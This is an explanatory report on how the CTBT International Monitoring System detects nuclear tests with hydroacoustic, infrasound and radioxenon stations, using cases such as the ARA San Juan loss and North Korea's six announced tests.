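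The other five stations use seismometers on islands. When sound in the ocean hits a steep underwater slope, part of it continues through the rock as a seismic wave called a T phase. This conversion makes the signal's arrival time and direction harder to measure. The IMS therefore does not use T phases to locate events, but it can locate an explosion in the water with as few as two hydrophone stations.

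Coverage is worse where land blocks the channel, and in polar seas, where the water is too cold for the channel to form. The National Research Council committee put the detection threshold below 1 ton for most of the world's oceans, and often below 100 kilograms. In coastal and inland waters it is generally around 10 tons. Hydroacoustic stations do not cover the Mediterranean, for example, but seismic stations can detect explosions of about 10 tons there.

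Noise from shipping could gradually raise these thresholds. Over 40 years, deep-ocean noise in the north-east Pacific rose by 10 to 12 decibels, at least a tenfold increase in sound power, at frequencies of 30 to 50 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). These frequencies are within the range the stations monitor.

### Recognising an explosion in water

An underwater explosion produces a bubble of hot gas. The bubble expands too far, the surrounding water squeezes it back, and it rebounds, sending out a second pulse of sound. This "bubble pulse" can repeat several times as the bubble rises. For TNT, a standard empirical formula gives the delay between the explosion and the first bubble pulse:

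T = 2.11 W^(1/3) / (d + 10)^(5/6)

T is the delay in seconds, W the mass of TNT in kilograms and d the depth in metres. A larger charge makes a larger bubble, which takes longer to collapse, while the higher pressure at greater depth makes the bubble collapse faster. For 102 kilograms at 30 metres, the delay is about 0.46 seconds. One ton at 90 metres gives almost the same delay, so analysts need to know the depth to work out the size of the charge.

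At a distant station, the two pulses may overlap. The second pulse then strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, leaving regular ripples in the signal's spectrum. With a delay of 0.46 seconds, the ripples are about 2.2 Hz apart. The IDC's software uses cepstral analysis to look for this pattern. A shallow explosion whose gas bursts through the surface produces no bubble pulse, so the lack of one does not rule out an explosion.

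The software also measures how much of the signal's energy is at high frequencies. Most earthquake signals that reach the hydrophones have little energy above 30 Hz, while an explosion in the water has plenty across the whole monitored range of 1 to 100 Hz. Antarctic ice, underwater volcanoes and a few earthquakes also produce strong high-frequency sound, but analysts can often rule out ice and volcanoes by location.

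Sound alone, like seismic waves, can't show whether an explosion was nuclear, because a large chemical charge produces the same kinds of sound. But large chemical explosions in the water are extremely rare, and the IMS locates only a handful of purely hydroacoustic events a year. Analysts can therefore study each one closely, which would be impossible with the tens of thousands of seismic events.

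### The loss of the San Juan

The Argentine submarine ARA San Juan disappeared in the South Atlantic on 15 November 2017. Hydrophones at Ascension Island and the Crozet Islands, about 6,000 and 7,700 kilometres away, recorded a signal from a sudden underwater event near the submarine's last known position. The IDC's automatic software, which its designers had optimised for nuclear explosions and few false alarms, did not report an event. CTBTO analysts found the signals only after they began a special search on 20 November.

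On 1 December the Argentine Navy tested the system by dropping a depth charge equivalent to about 100 kilograms of TNT. Both stations recorded it, and the analysts' estimated location was 39 kilometres from the announced drop point. The uncertainty was much larger, with a 90 percent ellipse covering about 37,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of 109 kilometres.

The ellipse for the submarine was almost as large, at about 34,000 square kilometres, when analysts used only the two hydrophone stations. Adding one Argentine seismic station from outside the IMS reduced it to 750 square kilometres. A year later, searchers found the wreck about 900 metres down, less than 20 kilometres from the estimated location.

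The recordings did not establish what had made the sound. The depth charge's bubble pulse followed the initial blast after the same delay at both stations, as expected, since the delay does not depend on distance. The submarine's signal also had an echo, after about a third of a second, but the delay was slightly shorter at Crozet than at Ascension, which is evidence against an underwater explosion.

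The submarine's signal was stronger than the depth charge's, but its source had not necessarily released more energy, because the strength of a signal also depends on the depth of its source. In a computer model of the route to Ascension, lowering a source from 50 to 300 metres reduced the loss along the way by about 15 decibels, a factor of about 30 in energy.

### Sound in the upper atmosphere

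Infrasound stations record sound waves between about 0.01 and 10 Hz, which the air absorbs so weakly that they can travel thousands of kilometres. Each station is an array of at least four sensitive pressure gauges, usually spread over one to three kilometres, and works much like a seismic array. Wind is a major source of noise, so pipes running out from each gauge average the pressure over a wider area.

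Sound that travels upward from an explosion bends back towards the ground if it reaches a layer where it travels faster than at the surface. The most important such layer is in the upper stratosphere, around 50 kilometres up. Both temperature and wind affect the speed there, and researchers combine them in an "effective sound speed", the speed of sound in still air plus the wind speed in the direction of travel.

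Suppose sound travels at 340 metres a second at the ground and 330 in still air at 50 kilometres. A following wind of 50 metres a second raises the effective speed at that height to 380, which is faster than at the ground, so the sound returns to the ground. Against the same wind the effective speed is only 280, and the sound continues upward. Some may return from the thermosphere, above about 100 kilometres, but the thin air there absorbs much more of the sound than the air lower down.

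These winds blow from the west in winter and from the east in summer in both hemispheres, according to *Infrasound stratospheric guiding and propagation simulations*. Stations east of an explosion are therefore better placed to detect it in winter, and stations to the west are better placed in summer. The National Research Council committee expected the lowest thresholds around January and July, when the winds are strong and steady. Location estimates are more accurate in spring and autumn, because stations in more directions may detect the sound.

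### How small an explosion in the air can the network detect?

The infrasound network is designed to detect and locate a one-kiloton nuclear explosion in the atmosphere at any time and place. In 2012 the National Research Council committee estimated that the 42 stations then operating could detect an explosion of that size across 80 percent of the Earth's surface, and that the full network would raise this to between 90 and 95 percent. In areas with good station coverage, such as the northern hemisphere, the threshold could be as low as tens of tons.

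Newer estimates account more realistically for changing winds and noise. Le Pichon, Hupe and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Models for Infrasonic Propagation*, simulated how sound weakens in a wide range of atmospheric conditions and combined the results with four years of hourly noise measurements from 53 stations. They checked their model of sound loss against recordings of Mount Etna eruptions. They concluded that, at any time of year, at least two stations would detect an explosion of about 500 tons with 90 percent probability, so the network already met its one-kiloton goal. But the threshold can vary by a factor of ten, sometimes within half a day.

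The infrasound network's detection threshold depends on how many stations must record the explosion. Vergoz, Le Pichon and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking of fine scale infrasound IMS network performances in near real time*, calculated thresholds at three-hour intervals over a period of about 20 years for 64,800 points around the globe. For 2021 to 2025, with 53 stations, the threshold for 95 percent of the globe ranged from 80 to 600 tons when two stations were required and from 100 tons to 2 kilotons when three were required. Two arrays can locate an explosion by finding where the directions they measure cross, but a third provides a useful check. The network sometimes misses its one-kiloton goal under the three-station standard common in seismology.

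Coverage was weakest near the equator. The detection threshold rose above one kiloton when unfavourable winds, high noise and station failures coincided. The Hunga Tonga eruption on 15 January 2022 also reduced the network's sensitivity worldwide for several days.

The IDC also has to tell real events from the noise of ocean waves, thunderstorms, volcanoes and wind over mountains. In the network's earlier years, the IDC sometimes shut down its automatic infrasound processing because of too many false alarms. Infrasound can help identify underground explosions too, because the moving ground pushes on the air above it. The National Research Council committee recommended combining infrasound and seismic data for this reason.

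### Meteors and the Beirut explosion

Exploding meteors can be used to test infrasound detection without relying on simulations. American satellites that monitor the atmosphere and space for nuclear explosions, and are not part of the IMS, also record bright meteors. In *The Role of Source Geometry and Atmospheric Propagation*, Ronac Giannone and Silber (2026) searched IMS records for 623 meteors from a public list of these sightings, dating from September 2007 to May 2025. They found infrasound from 311 (about 50 percent), whereas earlier surveys implied a detection rate of less than 20 percent.

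The search was easier because the time and place of each meteor were already known. It also counted meteors recorded at only one station, which is normally too few to locate an event. The 311 meteors produced 573 detections, so at least 49 of them were recorded at only one station.

The network's 50 percent success rate for meteors can't be assumed to apply to nuclear explosions of similar size, because a meteor releases its energy high up and along a path, while a bomb releases it at one point. Meteors on steep paths were easier to detect than meteors of similar energy on shallow ones. Ronac Giannone and Silber attribute this to sound from a long, shallow path spreading out and entering the atmosphere's sound channels less efficiently. Some of the missed meteors may also have coincided with noise or gaps in the data.

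The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 released energy equivalent to almost 500 kilotons of TNT. Twenty of the 42 infrasound stations then operating detected it, including one in Antarctica about 15,000 kilometres away. The other 22 recorded no identifiable signal, even though the energy was almost 500 times the network's design goal. The direction of the meteor's path, the winds and the noise at each station affected which stations detected it.

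The explosion in the port of Beirut on 4 August 2020 was much closer to that goal. About 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate blew up, and most estimates put the yield between half a kiloton and slightly more than one. IMS infrasound stations recorded it from more than 2,000 kilometres away. The summer winds made it easier to detect at stations to the west.

### Keeping the stations running

The hydroacoustic network has so few stations that one failure can leave a large gap. Early in 2010 a tsunami destroyed the hydrophone station at Juan Fernández, off Chile. The Crozet station was already out of action, which left four of the six hydrophone stations working. *Re-establishment of the IMS Hydroacoustic Station HA04, Crozet Islands, France* (Haralabus, Stanley and colleagues, 2017) describes a 17-year effort, ending in December 2016, to bring Crozet into the network. The CTBTO certified the station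 in June 2017, five months before the San Juan disappeared. The IDC's standard method needs two distant hydrophone groups for a good location, so without Crozet the search would have had much less information about where to look.

At Diego Garcia, the cable to the northern hydrophones broke in March 2014, 189 kilometres from shore. The southern group kept working, but the northern one sent no data until 17 June 2026, after a repair ship had recovered both ends of the cable from the seabed and spliced in a new section. In July the CTBTO reported that all 11 hydroacoustic stations were fully operational, a first for any of the network's four technologies. The number of certified stations is an imperfect guide to coverage, because all 11 also counted as certified at the end of 2025, when half of the Diego Garcia station was still out of action.

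The infrasound network is still growing. Vergoz and colleagues estimated that a station in China, certified in August 2025, lowered the detection threshold by up to 500 tons in parts of the surrounding region. On 5 October 2026 the CTBTO certified another at Palmer Station in Antarctica, the last infrasound station that the United States had to provide. University of Alaska Fairbanks engineers brought about 8 tons of equipment and supplies there by sea, including more than 3 tons of batteries, according to the university's *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. Because fuel deliveries are difficult, the station runs on solar power and batteries and uses half as much power as other IMS sites. It must still be online at least 98 percent of the time.

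## How radioactive particles and gases show that an explosion was nuclear

The radioactive products of split atoms can show that an explosion was nuclear, while seismic waves and sound cannot. Within the IMS, only the radionuclide stations can collect these products. *Measurement of 37Ar to support technology for On-site Inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (2010)* describes such products as the ultimate confirmation that an explosion was nuclear.

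Without radioactive evidence, a government could lie about whether an explosion was nuclear. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) says that a state could in theory pass off a small nuclear test as a conventional explosion if no detectable radioactive gas leaked out. A state could also set off chemical explosives and claim a nuclear test, which *Determination of the Global Coverage of the IMS Xenon-133 Component* (Schoeppner and Plastino, 2014) calls a fake test.

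The method is about half a century older than the network. According to the National Academy of Sciences, routine American air sampling over the Pacific in 1949 revealed the first Soviet nuclear test, which the United States had not suspected.

### Measuring particles and gas

When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it leaves lighter nuclei called fission products, many of them radioactive. Neutrons from the explosion also make nearby rock, metal or water radioactive. After an explosion in the air, much of this material sticks to dust and travels with the wind.

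A particle station pumps air through a filter to catch dust. The filter sits for about 24 hours while short-lived natural radioactivity dies away. A detector made of very pure germanium then measures the energies of the gamma rays from the filter. Each radioactive isotope (a variety of an element with a particular number of neutrons) emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. These appear as peaks in a spectrum, which analysts use to identify the isotopes and measure how much of each is present.

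The National Research Council committee noted that debris from an atmospheric explosion would remain detectable for more than a week, even if it mixed through the entire atmosphere. The committee judged that in most places the particle stations would very likely detect atmospheric explosions of less than a ton, far below the infrasound network's threshold. But the particles take days to reach the stations and give only a rough location for the explosion.

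Rock holds back most particles from an underground explosion, so the network looks for xenon gas instead. Xenon makes up less than one part in ten million of ordinary air, so a station has to concentrate it before measuring its radioactivity. The equipment removes other gases and traps the xenon on an adsorbent, a material that xenon atoms stick to.

Some stations measure the xenon with a germanium detector. Others look for the electron and gamma ray that a decaying xenon atom often emits at almost the same moment. The gas sits in a plastic cell that detects electrons, inside a crystal that detects gamma rays. Stray radiation rarely triggers both together, so counting only signals that appear in both at once removes most of the background.

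IDC analysts rank particle samples from 1 to 5, and the highest-ranked samples go to the network's laboratories for a second measurement. A few samples a year reach level 5 because of harmless sources, such as reactors that make medical isotopes. Radioactivity in a sample proves that a nuclear reaction took place, but analysts still have to show that the source was an explosion.

### Four isotopes of xenon

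The IMS measures four radioactive isotopes of xenon. An "m" after an isotope's number means that the nucleus holds extra energy, which it later releases. The half-life is the time in which half the atoms decay. The gas may take two weeks to reach a station, so the table shows how much of each isotope would remain after that time if no more of it formed along the way.

| Isotope | Half-life | Share left after 14 days |
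|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.14 hours | Less than one part in 100 billion |
| Xenon-133m | About 2.2 days | 1.2 percent |
| Xenon-133 | 5.24 days | 16 percent |
| Xenon-131m | 11.84 days | 44 percent |

Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.24 days, so 14 days is 14 / 5.24 = 2.67 half-lives, after which 0.5^2.67 = 0.16, or 16%, of it remains. It is the most useful of the four because an explosion produces a lot of it and enough reaches the detectors before decaying. Most of it forms after the explosion, as other fission products such as iodine decay. Schoeppner and Plastino estimate that a one-kiloton explosion initially produces about 10¹³ becquerels (Bq, decays per second) of xenon-133, and that this rises to a maximum of about 10¹⁶ Bq between a day and a week later.

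Winds can dilute the gas by an unknown amount, but they dilute all four isotopes equally. The ratio between two isotopes therefore changes only through radioactive decay, once the gas has separated from the iodine that produces more of it:

R(t) = R₀ × 2^(−t/9.4)

The ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-131m, measured by their radioactivity, halves every 9.4 days because xenon-133 decays faster. A ratio that starts at 28 falls to about 10 after two weeks, so an analyst who knew the starting value and measured 10 could work out that the gas was about two weeks old.

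In practice, the starting value depends on what happened underground. In *Characterization of CTBT-Relevant Radioxenon Detections at IMS Stations Using Isotopic Activity Ratio Analysis*, Liu, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tried this on a sample collected in Japan about eight weeks after North Korea's 2013 test. Assuming a uranium bomb, they estimated that the explosion occurred 47.3 days before the end of sampling, with a 95 percent range of 41.7 to 51.7 days. The true figure was 54.5 days. Their range accounted for measurement uncertainty but not for possible errors in their simplified model of the gas underground. An isotope date can support a link with a seismic event, but the seismic record gives the time far more accurately.

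### Telling a bomb from a reactor

A nuclear explosion makes fission products in an instant, while a power reactor makes them continuously for months. In the reactor, short-lived xenon-135 decays or absorbs neutrons as fast as it forms, but longer-lived xenon-131m keeps building up. Fresh gas from an explosion therefore contains a higher proportion of short-lived isotopes than reactor gas does.

*Discrimination of nuclear explosions against civilian sources based on atmospheric xenon isotopic activity ratios* (2010) describes a method meant to separate explosions from civilian releases using this difference. Analysts plot the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 against the ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-131m. A line on the plot separates explosions from most civilian sources, even when the time of the explosion is unknown. After the Fukushima reactor accident in 2011, a Japanese station measured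 all four isotopes in a few samples, and the results fell on the reactor side of the line.

The plot requires all four isotopes, but xenon-135 usually disappears within days. A late sample may contain only xenon-133 and xenon-131m, and their ratio after a delayed leak can look like that of ordinary industrial gas. In the 2013 samples from Japan, the ratio was within the station's normal range but the two concentrations taken together were not, so Liu and colleagues recommend examining the concentrations as well as the ratio.

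Conditions underground can also shift the ratios. The explosion melts rock, which collects at the bottom of the cavity. Some of the iodine condenses into this molten rock, while the existing xenon stays in the gas above. Xenon that later forms from the trapped iodine may never join that gas. The standard calculation assumes that everything stays mixed and that nothing leaks out early, but neither assumption is likely to be exactly true.

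### Venting and seepage

Xenon can escape from an underground test in two ways. In prompt venting, the pressure of the explosion drives gas out through cracks or a failed seal soon after detonation. In seepage, gas moves slowly through fractures over weeks or months. Drops in air pressure as the weather changes help draw the gas out of the ground, a process called barometric pumping.

If xenon vents soon after the explosion, the network has a better chance of identifying a nuclear test, because more of the xenon is still radioactive and the four-isotope plot may still work. Gas can continue to seep out after a test that seemed well sealed, but it loses radioactivity while underground. Delaying the release of xenon-133 by 30 days reduces its radioactivity by a factor of about 50.

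An experiment in Nevada on 18 October 2023 showed how gas can get past a seal. Foxe and Morris report in *Series of Chemical Explosive Experiments with Subsurface Noble Gas Transport and Atmospheric Releases* that the team set off 13.58 tonnes of chemical explosive in a tunnel, with radioactive xenon-127 as a tracer. The shock moved the end of the tunnel's plug by more than 5 centimetres, but no gas vented promptly. The gas flowed quickly through the volcanic rock and into the tunnel beyond the plug. It reached the open air only when the team later ventilated the tunnel, and sensors 3.5 kilometres away then detected the xenon. The experiment did not reproduce the heat of a nuclear explosion.

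Past nuclear tests are a better guide to how often xenon escapes. The National Research Council committee concluded that prompt venting may produce detectable xenon off site in at least half of underground tests near one kiloton or larger, even when the testers are experienced. It counted xenon as detectable above the IMS detection limits of 0.1 to 0.2 millibecquerels (mBq) per cubic metre. At 0.2 mBq, one xenon atom decays in each cubic metre of air about every 83 minutes. But "off site" only means outside the test site, and the nearest IMS station may be a thousand kilometres away.

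### Following the air back to its source

To find where the gas came from, analysts simulate how winds carry and spread it, a method called atmospheric transport modelling. The IDC uses a program called Flexpart, which follows many imaginary particles. At each step, it moves every particle according to the recorded wind and adds small movements to represent turbulence.

The program can run forwards from a suspected test site to predict which stations the gas will reach. It can also run backwards from a station to find where the air in a sample had been. The result is a set of dilution factors, one for each possible place and time of release:

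c = M × S

Here c is the concentration at the station, S is the amount released and M is the dilution factor. At distances of about 1,000 kilometres, M is typically between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹⁸ per cubic metre. If 1 percent of the xenon-133 from a one-kiloton test escapes, S is 10¹⁴ Bq. The concentration at the station, before allowing for decay on the way, could range from 1,000 mBq per cubic metre, which is easy to detect, to 0.1 mBq per cubic metre, which is at the limit of detection.

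If a station measures 1 mBq of xenon per cubic metre, a place with a dilution factor of 10⁻¹⁶ would have had to release 10¹³ Bq, but a place with a factor of 10⁻¹⁴ only 10¹¹ Bq. Analysts cannot tell from one sample which of the two it was. They narrow the possibilities by comparing samples from several stations and days, including those with no xenon, and by checking for a seismic event in the areas the xenon could have come from.

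The model is also coarse. Each square of the IDC's grid is about 55 kilometres across, and the simulation gives one value every three hours, while a station samples air at a single point for 12 or 24 hours. Small errors in the wind data can put a narrow simulated plume on the wrong side of a station. Transport modelling can show that a seismic event is a plausible source of the xenon, but seismic waves locate an underground explosion much more precisely.

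### The chance of detection

The table compares estimates of the chance that at least one station would detect a test within 14 days. The National Research Council published the first three, based on CTBTO calculations, and the other two come from Schoeppner and Plastino.

| Test | Network | Assumed release | Average chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton in the atmosphere | 79 particle stations | Particles enter the air directly | 97 percent |
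| 1 kiloton underground | 39 xenon stations | 10 percent of the xenon at once | 88 percent |
| 1 kiloton underground | Xenon equipment at all 80 stations | 10 percent of the xenon at once | Nearly 97 percent |
| 1 kiloton underground, on land | 39 xenon stations | 1 percent of the xenon within three hours, no industrial background | 64 percent |
| 1 kiloton underground, on land | 39 xenon stations | 1 percent of the xenon within three hours, with industrial background | 60 percent |

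The 88 percent figure depends on how much xenon leaks as well as on the network. If nothing escapes, the chance of detection is zero. If half of all one-kiloton tests leaked 10 percent of their xenon and the other half leaked none, the average chance would be 44 percent. The 88 percent figure also assumes 39 working xenon stations, but only 26 were certified at the end of 2025.

Schoeppner and Plastino also give a global average of 76 percent with industrial background. This figure is less relevant to a secret underground test because it includes explosions at sea, for which they assumed a yield of 10 kilotons and the release of all the xenon. Even the 60 percent figure for land depends on a lenient standard. At stations with a lot of background, they counted a test as detected if it added one standard deviation, a measure of the background's usual variation, to the xenon in a sample. Ordinary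 fluctuations would often exceed that amount.

More sensitive detectors would not help in the 13 percent of simulated cases worldwide where the gas reached no xenon station within 14 days. Most of these cases were near the equator, where the trade winds meet and the air may hardly move towards a station. For atmospheric tests, the CTBTO also estimates a detection chance of only 30 to 90 percent in a few ocean areas near the equator.

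### Xenon from hospitals' suppliers and power plants

Hospitals use the short-lived isotope technetium-99m for medical scans. Manufacturers usually make its parent, molybdenum-99, by exposing uranium to neutrons for several days and then dissolving it, which releases xenon. Because the exposure is short, the xenon's mix of isotopes resembles a bomb's more closely than a power reactor's does. *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle to its use for nuclear explosion monitoring?* (2020) notes that the isotope ratios can be indistinguishable from those of an explosion.

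A few of these plants account for much of the world's background. In Schoeppner and Plastino's inventory for 2010, large plants released between 10¹¹ and 10¹³ Bq of xenon-133 a day, compared with about 10⁹ Bq for a typical nuclear power plant. The largest source, at Chalk River in Canada, released about 10¹⁶ Bq over the year. On average, it released as much every four days as a one-kiloton test would if 1 percent of its xenon-133 leaked. Production there ended in 2016, but other plants still operate.

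Bowyer, Kephart and colleagues (2013) proposed limiting each medical isotope plant's emissions to 5 × 10⁹ Bq a day, a level they considered acceptable for monitoring and achievable for large producers. Chalk River's average emissions in 2010 were more than 5,000 times that limit. The treaty gives the CTBTO no power to impose such a limit. The Wire Science quotes the organisation as saying that the American producer NorthStar and five others have voluntarily pledged to reduce the effect of their emissions.

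Another approach is to measure the emissions and subtract their effect. The American STAX project puts detectors in the chimneys of isotope plants and sends the data to a central store almost immediately. According to CBRNE Central, units are in place in Australia and Belgium. Analysts can use the data to calculate how much xenon a plant should have contributed to a particular sample. They still need an accurate wind model, and the method does not cover plants without detectors.

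Miley and Eslinger (2023), in *Impact of Industrial Nuclear Emissions on Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, found that global xenon coverage remained better than the treaty's planners had estimated, even with industrial background xenon and releases much smaller than the planners had considered. But the background greatly reduced the value of some individual stations. A good global average therefore doesn't ensure good coverage of a suspected test if the stations downwind of it are also downwind of an isotope plant.

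### Newer instruments and studies

Recent xenon systems collect samples more often. Karlsson, in a 2025 poster promoting the Swedish SAUNA III, says that it samples for six hours and that five units are in the IMS. Its detection limit for xenon-133 is 0.2 mBq per cubic metre, similar to that of older equipment that samples for twice as long. If a plume passes a station in three hours, a 12-hour sample dilutes it with nine hours of clean air, while a six-hour sample can contain twice the concentration. Shorter samples also show more precisely when the gas arrived, which helps trace it to its source.

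France's new system, SPALAX-NG, entered the IMS after its certification in 2021 (Couchaux, 2025, *Perspective for SPALAX-NG improvement*). Lithuania started a national network at the end of 2024, with one SAUNA III and three smaller detectors near its borders. Additional stations like these could detect a plume that misses the IMS stations.

Better measurements of xenon-131m may be especially valuable. In an abstract in CTBTO's *Atmospheric and Subsurface Radionuclide Background and Dispersion* (2025), Martin Kalinowski reports that gas from medical isotope plants differs from explosion gas whenever xenon-131m is present, contrary to earlier simulations. If this holds up, a sample that once looked ambiguous could be attributed to a plant. Kalinowski, Yamba and Steinhauser compare three ratios at once in *Nuclear event source type characterization with three-dimensional spatial analysis of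 radioxenon isotopic activity ratios*. They view the plot from an angle at which simple decay does not move a sample, so old and fresh gas from the same type of source appear in the same place.

Industrial xenon can also make a small release harder to locate. In *Impact of Nuisance Background on Source Location*, Eslinger, Sarathi and colleagues (2025) simulated 384 releases, each containing one ten-thousandth of the xenon-133 from a nuclear explosion. They added emissions from one isotope plant and one power plant, then used a computer to estimate where and when each release had occurred. With 84 samplers, the release generally had to add 1 to 5 mBq per cubic metre to at least one sample to overcome most of the interference. That is 5 to 50 times the detection limits given by the National Research Council. With only eight samplers, the location estimates were much less accurate.

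The largest source of error in the simulation was the weather model. Eslinger and colleagues created the samples with one model and traced them back with another to test what happens when the model does not match the winds. In practice, analysts always face some mismatch, and the IMS has far fewer stations in any one region than the 84 samplers in the study.

The xenon background is still changing. *Unusual high-level radioxenon detection episodes at several locations of the IMS NG network* (2025) describes long periods of raised xenon at Takasaki in Japan, at Wake Island in the Pacific, and at a Japanese station outside the IMS. New designs such as molten salt reactors could add to the background, because xenon can escape more easily from their liquid fuel than from solid fuel rods. Their emissions will depend heavily on how well operators trap the gas. Indonesian researchers are studying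 the possible effect on the IMS, following earlier work on an experimental molten salt reactor in China.

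## What the network recorded of North Korea's six tests

North Korea announced six underground nuclear tests between October 2006 and September 2017, the only ones any country has announced this century. All six took place at Punggye-ri, in the mountains of the north-east, and the IMS recorded every one. Another suspected test, in May 2010, remains in dispute.

The data on the first two tests in the table come mainly from the National Research Council. Those on the other four come mainly from CTBTO pages on North Korea (the DPRK): *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013), *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016), *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016) and *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017). The first three yields are Australian government estimates from DFAT's *Current topics*. The public radio station KGOU reported the two ranges for 2017.

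| Test | Magnitude (mb) | IMS stations | Estimated yield | Xenon at IMS stations | Infrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | Under 1 kt | Xenon-133 in Canada after about two weeks | None reported |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 61 | 1 to 4.6 kt | None | Very small signal |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 96 | 5 kt (3 to 13) | Xenon-133 and xenon-131m in Japan after 55 days, and lower levels in Russia | Two stations |
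| 6 January 2016 | 4.85 | 77 | 3 kt (up to 12) | Xenon-133 in Japan after about six weeks, inconclusive | CTBTO mentions none |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | Over 100 | 7 kt (up to 25) | None that the CTBTO promptly linked to the test | CTBTO mentions none |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 134 | 120 to 160 kt (CTBTO: 100 to 600) | None | One station |

The yields for the two 2016 tests come from the National Research Council's magnitude formula, with a slope of 0.75. The main figure uses A = 4.45, which suits North Korea's hard rock, and the upper figure uses Nevada's value, 4.05. For the 2013 test, the same method gives 4 to 14 kilotons, close to the Australian range.

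### An unfinished network and the first test

The 2006 explosion was the smallest of the six, and the network was only 60 percent operational at the time, according to CTBTO's *DPRK nuclear tests*. Stations as far away as South America still recorded it. CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* reports that governments had a first automatic estimate of its time, place and size in less than two hours. The CTBTO had to take resources from other work so that analysts could issue their reviewed bulletin two days after the test, instead of the usual ten or so. The location estimate covered 880 square kilometres, just within the treaty's limit of 1,000 for an inspection.

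Confirming that the explosion was nuclear was harder. The network had only ten of its 40 planned xenon systems, and the one at Ussuriysk, in the Russian Far East, was not operating. The nearest working system was at Yellowknife in northern Canada, 7,500 kilometres away.

Three CTBTO scientists, Paul Saey, Andreas Becker and Gerhard Wotawa, described in 2007 how they linked the gas at Yellowknife to the test. Their wind model predicted that xenon from Punggye-ri would arrive on 22 October, with peaks on the 23rd and 27th. The station measured raised levels of xenon-133 on 21 and 25 October and somewhat lower levels in between. The pattern matched the prediction but came about two days early. They also traced the air backwards to rule out other known sources closer to the station. They concluded that the most realistic explanation was a release typical of a one-kiloton nuclear explosion in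 Korea.

The double peak could not be used to determine when the gas had leaked, because the model produced the same pattern for releases up to two days after the explosion. Mountains in Alaska and northern Canada probably caused the pattern by shaping the plume. Laboratories remeasured the filters from the particle stations in Japan and Alaska and still found nothing, which is normal for a well-contained underground test.

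One isotope at one distant station was fairly weak evidence, but other countries had more. Swedish researchers working in South Korea detected both xenon-133 and xenon-133m. The United States collected radioactive debris from the air on 11 October and announced on 16 October that the explosion had been nuclear, five days before xenon reached Yellowknife.

### The missing xenon of 2009

By May 2009 the network had grown from 89 to 130 seismic stations and from 10 to 22 xenon systems, some of them close to North Korea. According to CTBTO's *2009 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2009), governments received the first automatic estimate 90 minutes after the explosion, before North Korea announced it. The final location estimate covered 265 square kilometres.

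Four days after the 2009 test, CTBTO's *Homing in on the event* (2009) predicted that any xenon would reach stations in Japan, Russia or the Philippines between 1 and 3 June. None of the stations detected any. Discover's *The Mystery of the Missing Xenon* reported that it might already be too late to find xenon from the test.

One explanation is that the larger explosion sealed itself better. An underground explosion opens a cavity, which then shrinks slightly and squeezes the surrounding rock, closing cracks through which gas could escape. The National Research Council calls this a "stress containment cage" and notes that it may form more easily around a larger explosion. A test of a few kilotons could therefore leak less gas than a test below one kiloton.

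The gas may also have leaked too late to be detected. After seven weeks underground, only about 0.15 percent of the xenon-133 would remain, so the network could easily miss a small leak at that stage. The CTBTO's data cannot show whether the gas stayed underground or leaked in amounts too small to detect.

A third possibility is that the explosion was not nuclear. The infrasound signal was very small compared with the seismic one, which rules out a surface blast, such as one in an open-pit mine. A chemical explosion would therefore have required North Korea to bury thousands of tonnes of explosive and set it off all at once. Seismologists at a meeting in Vienna considered the explosion almost certainly nuclear, according to a news report quoted in Duck of Minerva's *The North Korean nuclear test*. The American government was more cautious than in 2006, saying only that North Korea had "probably"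 conducted a nuclear test.

### Tracing the xenon of 2013

A month after the third test, the CTBTO reported that its xenon stations had again detected no gas attributable to the explosion. Then three samples taken at Takasaki, Japan, between 7 and 9 April contained both xenon-133 and xenon-131m. Two samples from Ussuriysk on 12 and 13 April contained lower levels.

The CTBTO (2013) announced the detection on 23 April. Takasaki is about 1,000 kilometres from Punggye-ri, and wind modelling showed that the test site was a possible source. The ratio of the two isotopes was consistent with fission more than 50 days before the measurement, and the test had taken place 55 days before it. But CTBTO scientists were still working to rule out other sources, such as a reactor.

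Further study strengthened the case. In *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues (2014) found that the measurements were unique in the history of both stations. They concluded that the gas had probably come from the test and escaped about seven weeks later, in more than one release. Each release contained about 1 to 10 percent of the xenon that a 10-kiloton explosion would produce. They could not tell from the isotope ratios whether the bomb had used uranium or plutonium.

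In *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test*, De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2018) investigated how well xenon measurements alone could identify the source. They divided the map into squares and calculated the release from each square that would best explain the measurements, including those that found no xenon. They repeated the calculation with 51 versions of the weather data to allow for errors in the winds.

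Two areas fitted the measurements well, one around North Korea and the other near the border between China and Mongolia. Punggye-ri fitted better when the samples with the most xenon dominated the calculation, but the border area fitted better when the calculation gave heavy weight to samples with very little xenon, which industrial sources could easily have affected. Without the seismic location, analysts would have had two plausible sources to investigate.

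The seven-week delay could have a natural cause, such as barometric pumping, or workers may have let the gas out by opening a tunnel. If they did, the IMS's best xenon evidence came from a release that North Korea could have avoided.

The evidence after the January 2016 test was weaker. Takasaki measured raised xenon-133 in five consecutive samples about six weeks later, but detected no other xenon isotope. De Meutter and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test using long-range atmospheric transport*, showed that a release from Punggye-ri could explain these measurements. They calculated that xenon-131m from such a release would have been below Takasaki's detection limits, so its absence was not evidence against the test site as the source. They also found that no single civilian source in normal operation could explain the measurements, although they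 could not exclude a source close to the station.

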